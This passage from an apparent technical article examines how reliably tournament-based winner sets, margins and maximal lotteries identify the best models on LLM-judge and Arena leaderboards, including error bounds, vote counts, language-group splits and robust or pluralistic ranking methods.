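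The same difference makes errors on close pairs matter more in a tournament than for scores. Brocai and Becker argue that reversing a nearly even result hardly changes the Bradley–Terry scores. Across their 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter. In a tournament, however, a close result counts as much as a clear one. Leading models tend to be close in strength, so the errors that change scores least can easily change the winner set. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards of similar models.

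### From a margin to a probability

A margin counts how many results would have to be wrong, but not how likely those errors are. Suppose ten models play a full round robin, and each of the 45 results independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. A result is wrong if the same judge, given an unlimited supply of similar questions, would favor the other model on most of them.

If a winner has margin m and fewer than m results are wrong, correcting the errors can't remove it from the winner set. The chance that fewer than m of the 45 results are wrong is therefore a lower bound on the chance that the model is a true winner. The bound is 33.5% for margin 2 and 92.7% for margin 5, the highest possible among ten models.

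These figures are pessimistic because they count any m errors as enough to remove the winner, but most sets of m errors would not remove it. In the six-model tournament, only nine of the 105 possible pairs of reversals remove F.

For the uncovered set, we can derive a much better bound from the number of routes. This is our own derivation, not a published result. A winner x with margin m has at least m recorded routes of one or two wins to every rival. If x is not a true winner, there is some rival y to which it has no true route, so every recorded route from x to y must contain an error. A two-step route contains an error with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and a direct win is wrong with probability 5%. The routes to y share no arrows, so the chance that all of them fail is at most 0.0975 to the power m. Adding this up over the nine possible rivals gives

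chance that x is not a true winner ≤ 9 × 0.0975ᵐ

| Margin of x | Upper bound from counting errors | Upper bound from counting routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.008% |

The gap widens with more models. Among 20 models with the same 5% error rate, we expect 9.5 of the 190 results to be wrong, and the chance that fewer than two are wrong is 0.06%. Counting errors therefore gives almost no information about whether a winner with margin 2 is a false winner. Counting routes still limits that chance to 18%, and to 1.8% for a winner with margin 3.

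Using the actual routes gives a tighter bound. F has margin 2 in the six-model tournament, with four routes to A and two to each other rival. For each rival, we multiply the chances that each of F's routes to it fails, then we add these products across rivals. This gives an upper bound of 2.4%, compared with 17% from counting errors.

The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The 5% is the chance that a result is wrong given the votes we have seen.
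- Errors are independent. If one flaw in the judge affects many pairs, several routes can fail together.
- A true winner is a winner according to this judge. If the judge consistently prefers longer answers, for example, a high margin doesn't show that people would agree.

Error rates are often reported instead as the chance that a true result comes out reversed. We can then make a similar argument starting from the true results. If x is truly a loser, some model y covers it, and none of the nine possible routes from x to y exists. Each route can appear by mistake with probability at most 5%, because at least one of its arrows has to be wrong. A margin of 2 requires at least two false routes, which happens with probability at most 7.1%. For a margin of 3, the probability is at most 0.8%. These bounds apply to a model chosen in advance. As many as nine of the ten models could be losers, so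 the chance that any loser shows a margin of 3 could be up to nine times as high, or 7.5%.

Under the Banks set, routes aren't enough to make a model a winner, but we can use the group that it tops. If the group has three members, three results put them in order, and one result for each of the seven outsiders shows that that outsider doesn't beat the whole group. The chance that all ten results are right is 60%, which is a better guarantee than the 33.5% we get by counting errors for a winner with margin 2.

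### How votes determine the error rate

If a model wins a pair by p votes to q, the chance that the majority is wrong is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (p − q)/√(p + q). This estimate assumes that the votes are independent and that we had no reason to favour either model before seeing them.

| Result | Value of (p − q)/√(p + q) | Chance that the majority is wrong | Changed votes needed to reverse it |
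|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.4 | 34% | 3 |
| 520–480 | 1.3 | 10% | 21 |
| 526–474 | 1.6 | 5% | 27 |
| 70–30 | 4.0 | 0.003% | 21 |
| 5,200–4,800 | 4.0 | 0.003% | 201 |

A model that wins 52% of 1,000 votes therefore has about a 10% chance of being the weaker of the two. If all 45 results were this close, the route bound would be 34% for margin 2 and 6.7% for margin 3.

A vote-weighted margin doesn't measure confidence on its own. It takes 21 changed votes to reverse either a 520–480 result or a 70–30 result, but only the 70–30 result is almost certainly right. The number of changed votes needed grows with the gap between the two totals, while the random error in that gap grows with the square root of the number of votes.

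The number of independent votes may also be smaller than the number of judgments. If a judge compares two models on 500 questions in both orders, and the order never changes its verdict, we have 1,000 judgments but only 500 independent votes. A result of 520–480 is then equivalent to 260–240, and its chance of being wrong is 19% instead of 10%.

Asking the judge the same question again has a similar limit. If a judge errs at random 20% of the time, taking the majority of three attempts reduces the error rate to about 10%. More attempts can reduce it further, but they don't show which model would win on other questions or correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

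Alqithami gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one arrow is wrong, based on the number of votes and the true win rate for each pair. With ten models, 1,000 votes per pair and true win rates of 55%, the bound is 61%, while the normal approximation gives a chance of about 3%. At true win rates of 52%, the bound exceeds 100%.

Simulation avoids such loose bounds. Alqithami uses each pair's votes to draw a plausible true win rate, works out the uncovered set, and repeats this many times. The share of these sets that include a model estimates its chance of being a true winner. Alqithami tested a version of this on 12 records of elections and races, using a quarter of each record to recover the full uncovered set. The simulation got the whole set right 32% of the time, compared with 11% when taking each recorded majority at face value. He has not tested it on LLM judges.

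### Which comparisons to repeat

Spreading extra judgments evenly is wasteful, because many results have no effect on the winner set. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, any method that finds the whole uncovered set or Banks set must look up a number of results that grows with the square of the number of models. If the top cycle stays at a small, fixed size as models are added, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of models. A leaderboard where a few strong models beat all the others therefore needs far fewer judgments than one without a clear top group.

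These results assume that each lookup gives the correct answer, but an LLM judge's verdicts are noisy. Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, developed methods for noisy comparisons. In a dueling-bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to choose good options as often as possible. Their method for the uncovered set chooses each comparison as follows:

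1. For each pair, add an allowance for uncertainty to each model's observed win rate. The allowance is √(α ln t / N), where N is the number of votes on the pair, t is the number of comparisons so far, and α is a constant above 1/2.
2. Treat the pair as settled if one model's win rate is below 50% even with the allowance.
3. Count every model's routes to the others, treating each unsettled result as a win wherever this would create a route.
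4. Pick the model with the most routes. If settled results already give it a route to every rival, it is a winner.
5. Otherwise, compare it with the opponent most likely to beat it among those whose result against it is unsettled.

For the Banks set, the method builds a group of models one at a time, adding only a model that could plausibly beat all those already in the group. The LLM judge then re-compares the pair in that group whose order is least certain.

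The allowance is large because the method checks the results repeatedly as they arrive, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. After 45,000 comparisons, with α just above 1/2, a pair with 1,000 votes counts as settled only if one model has won more than about 57% of them. A single check at the 5% level would require only 52.6%. So an evaluator who keeps adding votes until a result looks clear can't use the error rates in the table above.

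Ramamohan and colleagues prove a limit on the total penalty for choosing losing models. Each pair's contribution is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between its true win rate and 50%, so a 51% pair can contribute up to 100 times as much as a 60% pair. A pair of winners contributes nothing, because choosing either is harmless. The method therefore aims to keep choosing winners, not to list them all or increase their margins. In the published reviews of *Dueling Bandits* (2016), NIPS reviewers pointed out that the experiments had fewer than 20 options and that the new methods only slightly outperformed an earlier one designed for Condorcet winners.

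To make one winner's place more secure, we can instead look for the results that contribute most to the chance that it is a false winner. In the earlier three-model example, x beats y by 550–450 (with about a 0.1% chance that this result is wrong), x beats z by 510–490 (about 26%), and y beats z by 505–495 (about 38%). Model x is a false winner mainly if both results involving z are wrong, which has a probability of about 10%.

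Suppose we can collect another 1,000 votes on one pair, and they split in the same proportions as before. Adding them to x and z would reduce x's chance of being a false winner to 7%, adding them to y and z would reduce it to 9%, and adding them to x and y would leave it at about 10%. The comparison between x and z is the best choice, although the result between y and z is closer. The dueling-bandit method would never choose y and z while x was its candidate, because it always compares the candidate with a rival.

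## Votes split by language: when many results change together

The route bound in the previous section assumes that errors occur independently, but results can also change together. If an arena attracts a different audience, or an LLM judge starts to favour long answers, the change affects every comparison and can reverse many arrows at once. Researchers can study such changes by splitting the votes by prompt language, even if they know nothing else about the voters.

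### How much the languages disagree

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf and colleagues split votes on 23 LMArena models by the language of the prompt. English prompts had 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two randomly drawn language groups favour different models, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. This chance was between 42% and 47% for the five most disputed pairs. In one of these pairs, Claude Opus 4 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts but lost in the other three languages.

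These percentages match the formula 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of a pair's votes that comes from the groups on one side, so they don't measure how strongly the groups disagree. They can't exceed 50%, and they are about 44% whenever English has two thirds of the votes and the other three languages disagree with it, even if each language's majority is only one vote.

Some of the groups are also tiny. The comparison between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 has 54 English votes, but only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. If voters in every language were evenly split on a pair, the three smaller groups would all disagree with the English group about one time in eight. With 253 pairs, chance alone could produce several such cases.

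*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) used more of the same release, with 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models. It fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores for languages, language families and types of task. The top five models' ranks in the language families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for a single type of task predicted votes on that type little better than the overall ranking did, so language seems to matter more than the type of task.

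Part of this movement must be noise, because a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models. Moondra and colleagues report that language groups separated the models more clearly than random groups of votes did. This is good evidence of real differences only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

They also report that 72% of decisive votes are canceled out by an opposite vote on the same pair (their abstract gives nearly two thirds). This figure doesn't show that groups disagree, because 72% would also cancel out if voters in every language preferred the better model 64% of the time.

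### Maximal lotteries and the bipartisan set

Khalaf and colleagues choose winners with a lottery, which gives each model a probability. A maximal lottery is one that wins at least half the votes on average against any opponent. For models i and j, let M(i, j) be the votes for i minus the votes for j, divided by all votes on the pair. A lottery with probabilities p is maximal if, for every opponent j,

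the sum of p(i) × M(i, j) over all models i ≥ 0

At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one quickly. The bipartisan set contains every model that has a positive probability in some maximal lottery. Dickey and Terzoglou define it for tournaments, where all wins count equally. Their version always lies inside the uncovered set, because if a lottery included a covered model, the model covering it would beat the lottery.

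A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. On the pooled LMArena votes, the maximal lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for evaluating AI agents because adding copies of a model doesn't affect the other models' probabilities. Also, a lottery that is maximal for two separate groups of voters is maximal for the combined group. No rule that picks winners without using chance can have this second property and always select the Condorcet winner.

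Khalaf and colleagues use an example with three models to show that maximal lotteries can be sensitive to the audience. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers agree, except that model 3 beats model 1 with 80%. We can work out the winners for any mix of the two groups from these vote shares.

| Share of English speakers | Model 1's votes against model 3 | Uncovered set and Banks set | Maximal lottery over models 1, 2 and 3 |
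|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 51% | 50.6% | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49% | 49.4% | 1, 2, 3 | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% |
| 0% | 20% | 1, 2, 3 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

When the English share drops from 51% to 49%, model 1 loses half of the probability, almost all of it to model 3. The winner set also grows from one model to three.

### Robust lotteries

A robust lottery is designed for the worst audience in a given range. The radius of that range, ρ, is the largest share of the audience that may move from some groups to others. At ρ = 0, the robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, the audience could be any mix of groups, including a single group.

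In the three-model example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. Its lowest win rate, over both groups and all opponents, is 40%. Always picking model 1 lowers this to 20%, against model 3 among Spanish speakers, and picking all three models equally often lowers it to 30%. Including model 2 helps because it beats model 3 in both languages. The robust lottery can't guarantee 50% because no lottery is maximal for both groups.

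On the LMArena votes, allowing any mix of the four languages gives a lottery over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. In repeated runs on resampled votes, o3 also received some weight, so the list depends somewhat on the sample.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the lotteries by computing them from 80% of the votes and evaluating them on the rest. As ρ rose, the worst group's win rate improved and the best group's fell slightly. The gap between the overall win rates on the two sets of votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2, so the robust lottery depends less on which votes happened to be sampled. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate on new votes, since the gap can also shrink because the win rate falls on the votes used to compute the lottery.

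The paper also gives a formula for choosing the radius ρ to allow for random error in the measured mix of groups. With four groups, 37,109 votes and 95% confidence, the radius is only about 2.5%, so a larger one mainly protects against a real change in the audience.

### What a high margin misses

In the three-model example, the two languages differ in only one result, and model 1 is a winner in both. Other audiences disagree about every result. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe six models that 60% of users rank in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. Model a wins every comparison by 60% to 40%. If the second group grows to just over 50%, all 15 results reverse at once and f becomes the Condorcet winner.

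In the comparison case, ten equal groups have different rankings but produce the same 60–40 results. Every user ranks f fourth, so no change in the mix of groups could make f beat all the others. Methods that use only pairwise vote counts, including Bradley–Terry scores, both winner sets, their margins and maximal lotteries, give the same results for both audiences.

Model a has a margin of only 1, but a model with the highest possible margin can drop out in the same way. In the six-model tournament, X beats a ring of five and has margin 3. Suppose X wins 70% of English votes and 30% of other votes against each rival, while the results within the ring are 60–40 in every language. If 60% of votes are English, X wins every comparison with 54%. If the English share falls to 45%, X gets 48%, loses all five comparisons and drops out of both winner sets.

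The vote-weighted margin also doesn't show that a modest change in who votes can change many votes together. With 1,000 votes on each pair, removing X takes 123 changed votes, or 41 in each of three comparisons. The new audience takes 60 votes from X in each of X's five comparisons, a total of 300. The margin is still correct, because 300 exceeds 123.

Near-copies of a model can also inflate a margin. If three almost identical versions of the runner-up replace it and form a cycle directly behind the leader, the leader's margin rises from 1 to 2. An audience that likes one version will probably like the others too, so the leader could lose to all three at once.

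### Margins for groups and audiences

Margins can still be useful if we compute them within each language group. No published study seems to have done this for the uncovered set or the Banks set. For the uncovered set, the calculation is as quick as before, but each group needs enough votes. The data that Khalaf and colleagues used has about 103 English votes per pair but only about ten Chinese ones. If 60% of Chinese-language voters prefer A to B, a sample of ten gives B the majority 17% of the time and ends in a tie 20% of the time.

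Winning in every group also doesn't guarantee winning overall. Suppose two groups each cast 100 votes on every pair:

| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 20–80 | 75–125 |
| A against C | 20–80 | 55–45 | 75–125 |
| B against C | 65–35 | 40–60 | 105–95 |

Each group's results form a cycle, so all three models win in both groups. In the combined votes, B beats both rivals and A loses to both.

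Individual results do carry over, because if x beats y in every group, x beats y in any mix. We can therefore treat disputed results like missing comparisons and count only routes on which all groups agree, which gives a margin guaranteed for every audience. In the English and Spanish example, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3 in both languages, so model 1 is always a winner. But it is not a "robust Condorcet winner", Khalaf and colleagues' term for a model that beats or ties every other model in every group.

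We can also count reversals that happen together as a single change. Gordienko and colleagues did this for benchmarks, where training on one task can change a model's results against many rivals. They studied other ranking rules. No published study seems to have applied the idea to the uncovered set or the Banks set when the audience changes.

One possible measure is the smallest share of the audience that must move between groups to remove a winner. For X in the ring example, this is just over 10%. With two groups, each pairwise result reverses at most once as the mix changes, so 23 models produce at most 254 different tournaments. With four groups, the 253 pairwise results divide the possible mixes into at most about 2.7 million regions, each with its own tournament. A computer could find the uncovered set for every region.

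Alqithami proves a simpler guarantee. If preferences within each group stay the same and every pair has the same mix of groups, no win rate can change by more than the share of the audience that moves. If every majority exceeds 50% by more than that share, no arrow reverses. In the ring example, this guarantees X's wins for shifts of less than 4%. X's wins actually withstand shifts of up to 10%, because its win rates in the two groups differ by only 40 percentage points.

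### Soft Tournament Equilibrium

An ordinary winner set can change abruptly when a single vote reverses a close result. Alqithami's Soft Tournament Equilibrium instead gives each model a score between 0 and 1 for membership of the top cycle and another for the uncovered set. It replaces each arrow with a strength that rises smoothly with the win rate P:

strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − 0.5)/τ))

The smaller the number τ, the closer the strengths are to ordinary arrows. For the uncovered set, the method then estimates how strongly each rival covers a model. A rival's covering score is high if it beats the model and there is little evidence that the model beats any third model that the rival doesn't beat. The model's score is 1 minus a smoothed maximum of its rivals' covering scores.

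Smooth scores make it possible to train a neural network to predict win rates that lead to the right winner set. They also limit the effect of many small changes at once. At τ = 0.035, the setting Alqithami tested, changing every win rate by up to one percentage point moves a model's uncovered-set score by at most 0.21, no matter how many close results reverse together.

But the scores are not probabilities of being a winner. If there are no votes and every pair counts as even, each model scores 0.625. A Condorcet winner can score lower than a model it beats when it beats both of its rivals with 50.1% of votes and one rival beats the other with 90%.

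Alqithami compared the method with alternatives that used the same data. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the predicted uncovered set overlaps with the correct one. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Soft Tournament Equilibrium | Best alternative listed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tournaments of 24, sets chosen by smooth scores | 0.628 | 0.642 |
| Simulated tournaments of 24, sets computed from predicted arrows | 0.668 | 0.633 |
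| 12 records of elections and races | 0.649 | 0.782 |
| 36 records of human rankings | 0.881 | 0.902 |

The systems had equal computing time in both simulated tests. The method had a clear advantage only when it trained with smooth scores but chose the winners by the ordinary definition. Even then, it found the exact winner set in only 1.2% of cases, while the two networks that predicted membership directly found it in 2.0% and 2.5%.

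On the real records, methods that worked directly from the vote counts did better. The human rankings are a limited test of winner sets, since 33 of the 36 had only one winner. Alqithami also did not test the trained method on LLM judges.

### Leaderboards that represent minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a leaderboard to include something for every large group of users. They call a list of k models locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. In the case with two opposite rankings, the list a, b, c is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes the list stable. With the ten different rankings, a, b, c is already stable because it includes every user's favourite.

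This guarantee is about representation and doesn't identify the best model. For k = 1 the limit is 100%, so any model may come first.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users built from Arena's rankings of 20 models in 20 prompt categories. When users within a category had very similar preferences, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five, and with wide variation it never failed. The researchers' own rankings were stable at every length.

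Their proofs guarantee much less. For a single list, the proved limit is slightly more than 16/k instead of 1/k, so it rules out nothing until the list has more than 16 models. For a full ranking, the limit is about four times as high. The method also requires control over which pairs each user judges, and the number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k, so it can't use Arena's existing votes.

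Moondra and colleagues instead propose publishing a small portfolio of rankings. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking gives the winning model a high enough probability of winning. At the same threshold, five rankings covered 96% of Arena votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. But this measure compares each vote with whichever ranking fits it best. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its reverse would together cover every vote, even if everyone voted at random. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that voters fall into five groups.

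### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking uses all the votes, which matters when some languages have only ten votes per pair. It also keeps every arrow if the results contain no cycles, as in the *Game Arena* results for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Those results combine all the roles, so the order could still differ by role.

A ranking is also easier to use than a lottery, because a company that wants one model for all its users can't easily act on advice to use model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 otherwise. If the company can tell which language a user speaks, choosing a model for each language may work better than choosing at random.

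Lanctot and colleagues also use maximal lotteries to rank models. They put the models with positive probability in the top tier, remove them, compute a new maximal lottery for the rest and repeat. In the three-model example, the English votes give the order 1, 2, 3, while the Spanish votes put all three models in one tier.

A company whose users differ from Arena's may only need to reweight the votes. About 71% of the votes that Khalaf and colleagues used were on English prompts. A company with mostly Polish users could give votes on Polish prompts more weight and refit the scores, which would still produce a single ranking.
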